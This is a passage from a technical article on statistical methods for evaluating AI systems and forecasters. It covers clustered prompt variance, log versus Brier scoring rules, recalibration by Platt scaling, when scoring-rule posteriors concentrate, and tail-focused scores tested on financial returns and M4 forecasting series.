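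For one model and one set of attacks, the ungrouped Bayesian estimate was 31%, with an interval so narrow that both ends rounded to 31%. Grouping by text lowered the estimate to 25% or 26%, depending on the measure of similarity, and grouping by human labels lowered it to 20%. Neither text-based interval included 20%, so if the human labels are right, the corrected estimates were still too confident. The estimates also changed because Llewellyn and colleagues weight all groups equally, so a large group of near-copies no longer dominates the average.

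**Rates that vary between prompts.** Suppose an evaluator runs J prompts R times each. Let m be the average success rate and V the variance of the rates between prompts. The variance of the observed average is then:

- m(1 − m) / (JR), according to the pooled binomial model
- (m(1 − m) − V) / (JR), if the evaluator only cares about these J prompts
- (m(1 − m) + (R − 1)V) / (JR), if the prompts are a random sample and the evaluator cares about new ones

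If a system is run five times on each of 40 prompts, and succeeds 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest, the pooled model gives a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points. The correct margin is ±3 points for these 40 prompts and ±14 points for new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites the same pattern in repeated tests of code writing, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

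*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Using 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

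**Test prompts unlike real use.** Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions similar to those in the test. If a system fails on 2% of coding requests and 10% of medical ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 6%. If users' requests are 90% coding and 10% medical, the rate is 2.8%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) models a domain's rate as a weighted sum of the rates in its subdomains. The weights have to come from information about real use, because the test results don't show how often users make each kind of request.

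The outcomes may also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute warns that automated graders tend to favour outputs from models in their own family, and proposes estimating the grader's bias and the system's performance in the same Bayesian model.

### When the score makes no difference

Updating with the log score and w = 1 reproduces Bayes' rule, so an evaluator who uses a Beta-binomial or hierarchical model is already doing a score-based update. The practical question is what would change if the evaluator used the Brier score instead.

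Suppose the questions fall into groups, the event happens with frequency f_g in group g, and the class allows any probability p_g for each group. Both scores are strictly proper, so the expected score for each group is lowest at p_g = f_g. Each group's probability can be set independently, so the best member of the class is the same under both scores and under any other strictly proper score. This result applies to the separate rates used by Kher and colleagues and, given a strictly proper score for several categories, to the category probabilities in *Don't Pass@k*.

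A wrong model is not enough to make the log and Brier scores give different best forecasts. The best forecast is the same under both even when the model is a single pooled rate, the most restricted class. If prompts differ, no single rate is right for all of them, but the expected score of a constant forecast depends only on the average frequency, so that average is the best constant forecast under both scores.

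Using the Brier score instead of the likelihood changes only the width of the posterior. For 14 successes in 20 and a uniform prior, the Brier posterior is a normal distribution centred on 70% and cut off at 0 and 1. With a learning rate of w = 1, its 95% interval runs from 39% to 96%, compared with 48% to 85% for the likelihood. To roughly match the likelihood's width at this frequency, the evaluator has to set w to about 2.4, which gives an interval from 50% to 90%.

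The scores also share a target when the class is restricted but contains the truth, because both are strictly proper. Jewson notes that replacing the log score in that case typically reduces statistical efficiency somewhat, so the evaluator needs more data for the same precision.

### When the score changes the target

The targets can differ when a single parameter is used for several groups and cannot fit them all. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% probability to half of its events and 95% to the other half, but 90% of the events in each half happen. The system is too cautious in the first half and overconfident in the second. An evaluator tries to correct it using Platt scaling without an intercept, so the same slope has to correct both halves.

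| | Events given 70% | Events given 95% |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 90% | 90% |
| Best slope by log score (1.04) | 71% | 96% |
| Best slope by Brier score (2.57) | 90% | 99.9% |

Updating with the log score leaves the forecasts almost unchanged. Updating with the Brier score corrects the cautious forecasts almost perfectly but makes the overconfident ones worse. One in ten events in the second half does not happen, and the log score penalizes a failed 99.9% forecast far more heavily than the Brier score does. More data will not make the two slopes converge, because each is the best possible under its own score.

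Someone who would treat 99.9% as certainty should prefer the log score's slope, while someone whose losses follow squared error should prefer the squared-error score's slope. Adding an intercept is better than using either slope alone. The best correction under both scores is then a slope of 0 and an intercept of 2.20, which turns both forecasts into 90%. The best corrections under the two scores can differ again if the system uses a third stated probability whose true frequency doesn't fit the same line.

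The same can happen in hierarchical models. *HiBayES* adds effects for the model, task difficulty and amount of reasoning on the log-odds scale. If these effects combine in some other way, the log and Brier scores can favour different success rates. The log score has an advantage for estimating an overall failure rate. If the model has an intercept and we ignore the prior, the fitted probabilities that minimise the log score average to the observed frequency, because the derivative of the score with respect to the intercept is zero only when they do. Minimising the Brier score does not guarantee this match with the observed frequency.

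### Counts, times and sizes of loss

Forecasting a count takes a whole distribution rather than the single probability needed for a yes-or-no outcome, and a simple model can fit one part of that distribution better by fitting another part worse. Suppose an evaluator counts an agent's harmful actions in each batch of tasks. Nine in ten batches have none and the rest have ten each, so the average is one per batch. The evaluator fits a *Poisson* distribution, a standard model for counts whose single parameter λ sets both the mean, λ, and the probability of a zero, e^(−λ).

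The *ranked probability score* is one alternative to the log score. For each possible count k, it takes the forecast probability of k or fewer, subtracts 1 if the outcome was k or fewer and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares.

| | Chance of no harmful actions | Mean number per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 1.00 |
| Best Poisson by log score | 37% | 1.00 |
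| Best Poisson by ranked probability score | 89% | 0.12 |

The log score and the ranked probability score are both strictly proper, yet updating with them gives estimates of average harm that differ by a factor of eight. The log score suits an evaluator who wants to know the total harm over many batches, and the ranked probability score suits one who wants to know whether the next batch will be clean. A model with a second parameter for clustering could answer both questions more accurately. Jewson argues more generally that a better-specified model would remove many of these problems.

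Extreme observations make times and sizes of loss harder to estimate. Jewson warns that, because the log score has no upper limit, removing one outlier or slightly changing the model's tails can produce very different estimates. Suppose an agent finishes 95% of its tasks in about 10 minutes and the rest in about 10 hours. A normal distribution fitted by the log score is centred at about 40 minutes, a time that hardly any task takes. A score that limits the influence of outliers can put the centre near 10 minutes, which is better for predicting a typical task but useless for budgeting computer time. For sizes of loss, the outliers may be what the evaluator needs to estimate.

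### Which evaluations could gain

| Evaluation task | Could a different proper score change the target? |
|---|---|
| Overall success or failure rate | No |
| Separate rate for each prompt or group | No |
| Graded answers with free category probabilities | No |
| Hierarchical model with few shared effects | Yes, if the effects do not combine as the model requires |
| Correcting an AI system's stated probabilities with a slope and intercept | Yes, if the true correction has another shape |
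| Counts, times and sizes of loss | Yes, often by a large amount |

The best candidates are therefore corrections to event forecasts, and models of quantities with more than two possible values. Even in these cases, the evaluator should first check whether a slightly larger class would remove the conflict, and needs a reason to prefer one kind of accuracy to another.

Changing the score would not fix the problems that now cause evaluators the most trouble. A Brier posterior counts near-duplicate prompts as separate evidence, just as a likelihood-based posterior does, unless the evaluator corrects for the dependence. If the test has the wrong mix of prompts, updating with either score will favor the forecaster that does best on that mix. Weighting the questions by how often users ask them would help under either score. For a benchmark like the one with 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions,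 the choice of weights matters far more than the choice between the log and Brier scores.

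## When does the posterior settle on the best forecaster in the class?

If an AI system gives 70% to half of its events and 95% to the rest, and 90% of each half happen, the best recalibration slope is 1.04 by the log score and 2.57 by the Brier score. Nobody recalibrating the system knows these values in advance. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a scoring-rule posterior concentrates on the best candidate as the number of resolved questions grows, even though no candidate is true.

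### The concentration result

Lemma 1 of the paper covers classes with a fixed number of parameters, such as a slope and an intercept. If the learning rate w tends to a positive constant, the posterior gathers around the predictive optimum θ* at the rate 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, a typical draw from the posterior is ten times closer to θ*.

The proof in their appendix also shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred near the candidate that scores best in the sample. For a single parameter, the variance is about 1/(wnH), where H is the second derivative of the expected score at θ*. In the example above, H is 0.26 for the log score, so with w = 1 the posterior standard deviation of the slope is about 0.20 after 100 questions, 0.10 after 400 and 0.02 after 10,000.

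In terms of losses, the paper makes three assumptions:

1. The prior density is positive everywhere and continuous near θ*. The prior probability of values far from θ* falls faster than any power of the distance.
2. Outside any neighbourhood of θ*, however small, every candidate's average score is worse than that of θ* by at least some fixed amount, with probability approaching 1.
3. Near θ*, the summed score is approximately a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Its gradient at θ*, divided by √n, is approximately normally distributed.

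None of these assumptions requires the true process to be known or to be in the class. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, proves similar results without a probability model, under conditions that apply to any sequence of average-score functions.

Severe misspecification alone therefore doesn't stop the posterior from concentrating. Suppose a system's forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes, and 30% of events happen whatever probability it gives. The best Platt scaling map then has a slope of 0 and an intercept of −0.85, which turns every forecast into 30%. The posterior concentrates around that map as reliably as it would around a good one.

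### Why the bad candidates lose their weight

The proof compares the posterior weight far from θ* with the weight close to it. Write S̄(θ) for the average score, S(θ)/n, and choose any neighbourhood N of θ*. By the second assumption, every candidate outside N eventually has an average score at least ε above that of θ*. Because the score changes smoothly, there is also a smaller neighbourhood U in which the average score is at most ε/2 above that of θ*. Let π(U) be the prior probability of U. After cancelling the common factor exp(−wnS̄(θ*)),

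(weight outside N) / (weight inside U) ≤ exp(−wnε) / (π(U) exp(−wnε/2)) = exp(−wnε/2) / π(U).

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, so almost all the weight ends up inside N.

For example, suppose w = 1, the gap ε is 0.02 points per question, and the prior probability of U is 5%. The bound falls below 1% after about 760 questions. Halving the gap doubles that number, but halving the prior probability of U adds only about 70 questions. So a poor prior is much easier to overcome than a small difference in score, provided the prior doesn't exclude θ*.

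The argument requires the average score to approach its expected value for all candidates at once. If the average score converged only for each candidate separately, then however large the sample, some bad candidate might still have a good average score by chance.

The rate is 1/√n because, near θ*, the score worsens with the square of the distance. A candidate at a small distance d from θ* scores worse by about Hd²/2 per question, so its weight relative to θ* is about exp(−wnHd²/2). This weight is close to zero only if d is much larger than 1/√(wnH).

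### What the AI system and its questions must be like

When a recalibration map is fitted to resolved questions, several of the conditions are about the process that produces the questions, the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

For the posterior to settle on the best map, each map's average score must converge as the number of questions grows. This happens if the questions are random draws from one pool and the system stays the same. An update to the system or a shift to harder questions can change θ* itself.

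The outcomes also can't depend on each other too strongly. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 resolved questions, 20 about each of 50 elections, and in the extreme case the 20 answers for each election are either all yes or all no. The evaluator then has only as much information as 50 independent questions would provide, and the best slope in the sample will typically be about 4.5 (√20) times as far from θ* as it would be with 1,000 independent questions. The posterior still concentrates on θ* if the number of elections keeps growing. If every question depends on the same election, more questions don't help, because the average score settles at a value that depends on who won.

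Finally, the scores need finite moments, meaning that extreme values are rare enough for averages and variances to be finite. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so its average is always finite. Under Platt scaling, the log score is at most |a · logit(p) + b| + ln 2, which has a finite average if the stated log-odds do. The normal approximation in the third assumption needs slightly more. When the questions are independent, it is enough for the squared log-odds to have a finite average. A system whose forecasts always stay between 0.1% and 99.9% meets both conditions, since its log-odds lie between −6.9 and 6.9.

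### What the set of corrections must be like

The class needs a fixed number of parameters and a single best member. Misspecification matters indirectly, because a strictly proper score guarantees a single best member only if the class contains the truth. Otherwise, the analyst has to check that no two members tie for best.

The conditions are easy to check for the log score with Platt scaling, because the summed log score is a *convex* function of the slope and intercept, so any local minimum is also a global one. Miller shows that, with convex scores, the posterior settles on the best forecaster if the average score converges for each candidate separately, there is a unique minimum inside the range of allowed values, and the prior puts some probability near it. There is at most one minimum if the system states at least two different probabilities, but there may be none if the forecasts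 sort the outcomes too well. For example, if every event given 80% happens and no event given 20% does, each increase in the slope improves the score, so no finite slope is best.

The Brier score isn't convex in the slope, and it penalizes very large slopes only mildly. In the example with 70% and 95% forecasts, an infinite slope would turn every forecast into 100% and have an expected Brier score of 0.100, compared with 0.095 for the best slope. After 100 questions with w = 1, this gap reduces the weight of very large slopes relative to the best one by a factor of only 1.7. After 1,000 questions, the factor is about 160.

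This is why the assumption about the prior's tails matters. If a prior treats all positive slopes as equally likely, with no upper limit, then under the Brier score the weights do not approach zero as the slope grows. The integral Z is therefore infinite, and there is no posterior, however many questions have resolved. Under the log score, the same prior gives a posterior once one event with a forecast above 50% fails to happen, because the penalty for that forecast grows without limit as the slope grows. A normal prior for the slope gives a posterior under both scores.

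The prior also has to include θ*. If an evaluator allows only slopes from 0 to 2, the Brier posterior in this example concentrates at 2, the closest allowed value to 2.57.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues cite other researchers' results that verify their second and third assumptions for the log score in two of the financial models they use. They leave other scores and models to future work because of substantial technical difficulties. Their financial models describe returns whose volatility depends on the past, which makes them much harder to analyse than a recalibration map. If questions are independent and log-odds stay within fixed limits, the Brier score of a Platt scaling map is smooth and all its derivatives are bounded. The evaluator then mainly has to check that there is a single best map with positive curvature around it. Plotting the average score over a grid of slopes and intercepts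 gives a good indication of this.

The last condition concerns the learning rate. Any fixed positive w satisfies it, so choosing between w = 1 and w = 2 affects how quickly the posterior concentrates but not where. A learning rate of 10/n fails because it gives the data the total weight of only ten questions, however large n is. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) gives a more general theorem that guarantees a rate of concentration for a constant learning rate only if that learning rate is small enough. The theorem also covers learning rates that shrink slowly towards zero.

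### Agreement with a frequentist

A frequentist might skip the prior, find the candidate θ̂ with the lowest summed score in the sample, and allow for sampling error by averaging forecasts over a normal distribution around θ̂. Theorem 1 in *Focused Bayesian Prediction* shows that, under the same assumptions, the resulting forecast and the posterior predictive *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event tends to zero.

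The proof relies on the fact that the posterior and the frequentist's normal distribution both concentrate around θ*. If the forecasts change smoothly with θ, as they do in Platt scaling, the average forecasts under the two distributions both approach the forecast of θ* and therefore each other.

Merging doesn't require the two distributions to have the same width. For the log-score slope in the example, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.20 after 100 questions, while the best slope in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.26 across repeated samples. The forecasts are still close. If both distributions are centred on 1.04, the corrected probabilities for a new 95% forecast differ by about half a percentage point after 100 questions and by about a tenth of a point after 400. An evaluator can therefore trust the posterior predictive to match the frequentist's forecast without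 trusting the posterior's width as a measure of uncertainty.

Merging also means that, with thousands of resolved questions, Bayesian updating makes almost no difference to the forecasts of a two-parameter map. A prior is most useful when few questions have resolved. The two methods agree on the best member of the class, which may differ from the truth.

### Two equally good candidates

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example of what happens when the class has no unique best forecaster. One candidate gives every event 20%, the other gives every event 80%, and half the events happen. The candidates are equally bad, so a sensible posterior would stay near 50:50.

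Instead, the posterior swings from one candidate to the other. Under the log score with w = 1, each event that happens multiplies the odds on the 80% candidate by four, and each event that doesn't happen divides them by four. After 100 questions, a split of 55 to 45 gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A split at least that uneven occurs 37% of the time by chance. The swings are smaller under the Brier score, but the same split still gives odds of about 400 to one.

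This example violates the second assumption, because the rival candidate is never worse by a fixed amount. Allowing every value between 20% and 80% solves the problem, because 50% is then the unique optimum.

A near-tie only delays the posterior from settling. If 60% of events happen, the 80% candidate is the better of the two, and the posterior eventually settles on it. After 50 questions, though, the posterior still fails to favour that candidate about 10% of the time. This failure would almost never occur if 80% of events happened.

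Recalibration can produce another kind of tie. Suppose a system gives 90% to every event in the sample, and 70% of them happen. A slope of 0.39 with no intercept changes the forecasts to 70%, as do a slope of 1 with an intercept of −1.35 and infinitely many pairs on the line between them. All these pairs get the same score, so the third assumption fails and the posterior can't settle on one pair.

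Wang and Yang treat ties like this as harmless because all the best parameters give the same forecasts. This holds as long as the system keeps forecasting 90%. If it later forecasts 60%, the first pair corrects this to 54% and the second to 28%, and the prior alone determines how much weight each pair gets.

### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

A stated probability of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves it at 0%. If an event given 0% happens, every map with a positive slope gets an infinite log score and a weight of zero. The normalising constant Z is then zero, so the posterior doesn't exist.

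The assumption of a finite expected score fails here. If events given 0% happen even occasionally, every map in the class has an infinite expected log score, so there is no best one. Under the Brier score, every map receives a penalty of 1 for each question where this happens. The shared penalty cancels out, and the other questions determine the posterior.

Evaluators who want to use the log score can cap the stated probabilities, but the cap affects the correction. Suppose 95% of the events forecast at 100% happen, and an evaluator fits a slope to those questions alone. The best slope is 0.64 if the cap is 99% and 0.32 if it is 99.99%. The first slope turns a 70% forecast into 63%, and the second turns it into 57%. Evaluators should therefore choose the cap as carefully as the prior.

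A posterior is still well defined when some candidates have an infinite score, as long as others have finite scores, but a limited sample may be misleading. Suppose events happen 99.9% of the time, and the only candidates are "always 100%" and "always 50%". The first has an infinite expected log score, so the second is θ*. After 500 questions, there is a 61% chance that every event has happened, in which case almost all the weight is on "always 100%". The first time an event doesn't happen, all the weight moves permanently to "always 50%". An evaluator who uses the Brier score would rightly keep the first candidate, whose expected score is 0.001 compared with 0.25 for the second.

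### A regression that learns too slowly

Posteriors can also do badly when no assumption fails, because the sample is too small. In the published version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data in which a coin toss determines the type of each observation. On tails, the inputs are random, and the outcome is noise with a variance of 1/20 plus 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs. On heads, the inputs and the outcome are all zero.

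The candidates are linear regressions on up to 50 inputs, and each candidate has normal noise with the same variance for every observation. They are wrong only about the noise, which is absent from half the observations. The best candidate by both the log score and squared error has the four correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two types of observation.

In samples of moderate size, an ordinary posterior put most of its weight on regressions with far too many inputs, not on this candidate. Until about 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best candidate. With up to 100 inputs instead of 50, the posterior took longer to recover. When the simulated noise was constant, the same method worked very well with either maximum number of inputs.

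The log score did not reveal the problem, because the posterior predictive scored better than the best candidate until about 100 observations. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute this to the averaging. The overfitted regressions disagree about most inputs, but when the inputs are zero they all predict roughly zero with little variance. Their average is therefore very confident on this easy half of the data, and its log score gains more there than it loses through errors on the other half. The candidates themselves remain poor, as do their predictions by squared error.

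Adding candidates can thus hurt an ordinary posterior, and whether this contradicts the lemma depends on how many there are:

- In a version of the experiment with a single regression on all 50 inputs, the number of parameters is fixed and there is one best candidate. The posterior eventually recovers, as the lemma implies, but only at a far larger sample size than a correct model would need. The example exploits the gap between the limit and the sample at hand.
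- With no limit on the number of inputs, there is no longer a fixed number of parameters, so the lemma doesn't apply. Grünwald and van Ommen expect that the posterior would never recover but haven't proved it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved permanent failure in a more artificial classification problem with infinitely many candidates.

In the *Supplementary material* to their published paper, Grünwald and van Ommen argue that, with independent observations and ordinary updating, the posterior can fail to settle on the best candidate only if there is too little prior probability near it or if an averaged forecast predicts about as well or better. A smaller learning rate fixes the second problem but not the first. In a variant with polynomial inputs, a learning rate of about 0.4 was enough for good predictions from 100 observations.

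Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the design to cause problems. But a smaller effect remained when the easy observations were no longer exactly zero. They also cite later work by De Heide, where a method that lowers the learning rate clearly beat ordinary updating on several real data sets.

A Platt scaling map has only two parameters, so a few hundred questions should be enough to avoid this problem. The risk is greater for a map with a separate slope and intercept for each of dozens of topics. An evaluator can check for the problem by comparing, on each new question, the average log score of individual maps drawn from the posterior with the log score of their averaged forecast. The first is never lower than the second, and the gap shrinks as the maps' forecasts converge. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend adding up the gaps over the whole sequence of questions, because a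 posterior that swings between two bad candidates can look concentrated at any one time.

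## How much accuracy is gained when the model is badly wrong?

A scoring-rule posterior concentrates on the best forecaster in its class, but that forecaster may be only slightly better than the one an ordinary Bayesian update would lead to. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues measured the difference on simulated returns, market data and economic series. Their experiments all forecast numerical quantities rather than yes-or-no events, and none involves an AI system. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better in this section, except where the text calls a score a penalty.

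### Scoring one tail of a forecast

Someone who fears large losses wants accurate probabilities for large losses and may care little about ordinary days. The *censored likelihood score*, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk introduced in 2011, measures accuracy in a chosen region A, such as the lowest 10% of returns:

- if the outcome y falls in A, the score is ln p(y), the log of the forecast density at y
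- if it falls outside A, the score is the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to everything outside A.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes this as censoring the forecast. Censoring leaves the forecast unchanged inside A and merges everything outside A into a single outcome. The ordinary log score then applies to the result.

Let α be the forecast probability of A. Inside A,

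ln p(y) = ln α + ln(p(y)/α).

*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) builds its score by adding two log scores, one for whether the outcome lands in the tail and one for how large it is if it does.

Without the term for outcomes outside the tail A, forecasters could raise their expected score by exaggerating the tail's probability. Suppose the true probability of the tail is 10% and a forecaster reports α. If the score is ln p(y) in the tail and zero elsewhere, the expected score contains 0.1 ln α, which is highest at α = 1, so the forecaster should claim that an extreme outcome is certain. With the outside term, the expected score contains 0.1 ln α + 0.9 ln(1 − α), which is highest at the true probability, α = 0.1.

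*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that scores built this way are *strictly locally proper*, meaning a forecast gets the best expected score only if it matches the truth throughout A. Two forecasts that agree on A get the same score however much they differ elsewhere. If the model class is misspecified, updating on this score can therefore improve the forecast in one tail while making it worse everywhere else.

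### A symmetric model for skewed returns

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues simulated 2,500 daily returns whose volatility drifts up and down at random and whose distribution is skewed, with a long tail of losses and a short tail of gains. They then forecast each return with a Gaussian *ARCH(1)* model (for "autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity"). In this model, the return yₜ is normally distributed with mean θ₁ and variance

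σₜ² = θ₂ + θ₃(yₜ₋₁ − θ₁)².

A large move yesterday makes today's forecast wider. The model is wrong because it uses only the previous day's volatility and because a normal distribution can't be skewed.

The researchers computed the first posterior from 500 returns and used it to forecast the 501st. They then added that return to the data, updated the posterior and forecast the next return, continuing until they had 2,000 forecasts. They used a learning rate of w = 1 for both the log score and the censored scores.

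| Score used for updating | Log score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (ordinary Bayes) | −1.3605 | −0.4089 | −0.2745 |
| Lowest 10% of returns | −1.4442 | −0.3943 | −0.3833 |
| Highest 10% of returns | −3.0067 | −1.4157 | −0.2397 |

Each update does best on its own score. Compared with ordinary updating, updating on the upper tail raises the upper-tail score by 0.035, so the forecasts gave about 3.5% more probability, on a geometric average, to the outcomes in the censored data. But it lowers the log score by 1.65, so the forecasts gave the actual returns only about a fifth as much density, on the same kind of average.

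When the update used the upper tail, the normal curve fitted large gains well only by misplacing the losses. Returns fell below the forecast's 10th percentile 47% of the time, when they should have done so 10% of the time.

The gain was smaller in the lower tail, at 0.015, because the ordinary forecasts were already close to the truth there. The advantage was clearly visible only after about 600 test points. Updating on the *continuous ranked probability score*, a version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities, hardly helped, raising that score from −0.5299 to −0.5290. Like the log score, it depends on the whole distribution, so the two scores favour similar forecasts here.

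### Better models leave less to gain

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues repeated the experiment with two less misspecified model classes. The first, *GARCH(1,1)*, adds a multiple of yesterday's variance to the ARCH formula, so periods of high volatility can last. The second mixes a GARCH model with a skewed ARCH model, and only the mixing weight is unknown.

| Class | Upper-tail score, ordinary update | Upper-tail score, upper-tail update | Log score, ordinary update | Log score, upper-tail update |
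|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH | −0.2745 | −0.2397 | −1.3605 | −3.0067 |
| GARCH | −0.2747 | −0.2347 | −1.3355 | −3.1207 |
| Mixture | −0.2447 | −0.2406 | −1.2901 | −1.2902 |

With the mixture, the gain in the upper tail falls to 0.004 and the damage to the log score almost disappears. But moving from ARCH to GARCH does not reduce the gain, even though GARCH is the better model overall. GARCH models volatility better, but its forecast is still symmetric, so the error in the upper tail remains. The gain depends on how wrong the model is about what is being scored.

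The table also shows that, in the upper tail, the bad model (ARCH) with a matching update scores better than the good one (the mixture) with an ordinary update. In the lower tail the mixture scores higher, at −0.3898 against −0.3943. All these figures come from one simulated series, so differences of a few thousandths are weak evidence.

The learning rate, w, seems to matter much less than the choice of score. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and other models with many parameters in *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021). They report that w has little effect on predictive accuracy once the sample is reasonably large. They set it to 1 throughout and leave its effect in small samples to future work.

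### Market returns and value at risk

The next test used 4,000 daily returns on the US dollar index and 4,000 on the S&P 500, with the last 2,000 of each held back for forecasting. Updating the ARCH model on a tail improved its score for that tail on both series. For the lowest 10% of S&P 500 returns, the score rose from −0.4975 to −0.4661.

Switching from ARCH to GARCH, a better model, helped more, raising the same score to −0.4251 with ordinary updating. Updating the GARCH model on the lower tail then added only 0.004, and with the mixture, the matching update did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

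Banks use such forecasts to calculate *value at risk*, a threshold that losses should exceed with a stated probability. If the probability is 10%, losses should exceed the threshold on 10% of days. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues counted how often returns crossed the thresholds calculated from the ARCH model, both for large losses and for large gains, which hurt investors who have bet that prices will fall.

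| Series | Tail | Ordinary update | Update on that 10% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Losses | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Simulated | Gains | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| US dollar index | Losses | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| US dollar index | Gains | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| S&P 500 | Losses | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| S&P 500 | Gains | 6.0% | 7.8% |

Updating on the matching tail comes closer to 10% than the ordinary update does in all six rows. A standard test of the frequency and independence of crossings rejects the ordinary forecasts in four rows and the tail-updated forecasts in one, S&P 500 gains. Updating on the wrong tail is much worse than not focusing on either tail. For the dollar index, updating on gains produces a loss threshold that returns cross on only 1.5% of days.

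The results were weaker for *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the days in the tail. Tail updating clearly improved these forecasts for losses on the dollar index, but not for gains. On the S&P 500, it did not clearly improve the forecasts for either 10% tail.

### 23,000 annual series

Forecasters in the 2018 M4 competition had to predict 100,000 economic and other time series. One category scored prediction intervals by a penalty equal to the interval's width plus, if the outcome fell outside the interval, 2/α times the size of the miss. Here 1 − α is the probability with which the interval was meant to contain the outcome. Dividing the penalty by the typical change in the series makes it comparable across series.

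Loaiza-Maya and colleagues forecast the 23,000 annual series up to six years ahead. They used the model behind the fourth-placed entry, an exponential smoothing model with normal errors, but replaced its maximum-likelihood fit with a posterior based on the interval penalty.

| Method | Mean penalty | Median penalty | Series on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 23.90 | 16.18 | 4,022 |
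| Second place | 27.48 | 16.09 | 4,532 |
| Third place | 30.20 | 18.47 | 3,547 |
| Fourth place (exponential smoothing, maximum likelihood) | 34.90 | 15.49 | 5,076 |
| Exponential smoothing, updated on the penalty | 34.04 | 14.70 | 5,823 |

The new update has the lowest median penalty and does best on the most series, but its mean penalty is 42% higher than the winner's because exponential smoothing fails badly on a few series. Changing the score did little to fix those failures. On the worst 1% of series, the update's penalty is at least 340, compared with 183 for the winner, which combines exponential smoothing with a neural network.

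The last two rows of the table use the same model, so comparing them gives the fairest measure of what the update adds. The mean penalty falls by 2.5% and the median by 5%. However, the fourth-placed entry used a single best set of parameters, while the new method averages over a posterior, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging.

### When the matching score does not help

A badly wrong model does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) simulated returns from a GARCH process with heavy tails (a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom) and forecast them with a Gaussian ARCH(1) model. They chose the parameters that scored best in the sample rather than updating a prior. Each forecast used at least 1,000 observations, so a posterior should give similar results.

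The experiment had two runs. The model's mean could vary in the first and was fixed at zero in the second. The table gives the score for the lowest 10% of returns over 5,000 test points.

| Score optimised | Mean free | Mean fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.568 | −0.568 |
| Lowest 10% | −0.520 | −0.565 |
| Highest 10% | −0.957 | −0.564 |

Optimising the lower tail improves the lower-tail score by 0.048 when the mean is free, but by only 0.003 when the mean is fixed. With the mean fixed, optimising the opposite tail improves the lower-tail score just as much.

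A simplified case with constant volatility explains the difference. Suppose returns follow the same t distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They fall below −0.95 on 10% of days, and on those days they fall below it by 0.73 on average. A forecast needs both numbers to do well on the censored score. A normal forecast centred at zero has only its spread to adjust:

- If it gives the tail the correct 10%, it puts the average excess at 0.35, about half the true figure.
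- If it is wide enough to get the average excess right, it gives the tail 23%.

A normal forecast with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 1.55 gets both numbers right, but it gives a 53% probability to returns above +0.95, which occur on 10% of days. A model can therefore do well in one tail and very badly in the other.

With the mean fixed, the model and the true process are both symmetric around zero, so any choice of the remaining parameters has the same expected score in either tail. The two tail scores therefore have the same optimum, and the difference between −0.565 and −0.564 is sampling noise.

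The true mean of the simulated returns was zero, so fixing the model's mean there added no error. But it prevented the tail-score update from adjusting the mean to improve accuracy in the tail. Martin and colleagues conclude that updating with a chosen score helps only if the model is compatible with the true process, meaning that some setting of its parameters can deliver the kind of accuracy that the score rewards.

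Among models that meet this condition, worse misspecification brings larger gains. With a free mean, the improvement in the lower tail was 0.048 for 3 degrees of freedom, 0.003 for 10 and 0.001 for 30, where the t distribution is close to normal. When the ARCH model was correct, optimising the lower tail did no better than optimising the log score.

A very crude model can still be compatible. Martin and colleagues also forecast 3,560 daily S&P 500 returns from 2006 to 2020. One of their models was a single normal distribution with free mean and variance, which ignores changes in volatility. Optimising for the lower tail raised this model's lower-tail score from −0.475 to −0.403, and raised a GARCH model's from −0.359 to −0.337. The crude model gained more but still scored lower than the GARCH model fitted in the ordinary way.

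Even real gains can be hard to detect. Martin and colleagues estimated how many test points a standard test at the 5% level would need to tell two forecasts apart. The number is

3.84 × (variance of the score difference) / (average score difference)².

With 3 degrees of freedom and a free mean, about 20 test points were enough to distinguish a forecast optimised for one tail from a forecast optimised for the other, but it took more than 1,500 to show that a tail-optimised forecast beat the log-score forecast in the tail it was optimised for. With 30 degrees of freedom, the upper-tail advantage was too small to detect with any reasonable number of test points.

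### What a single slope can correct

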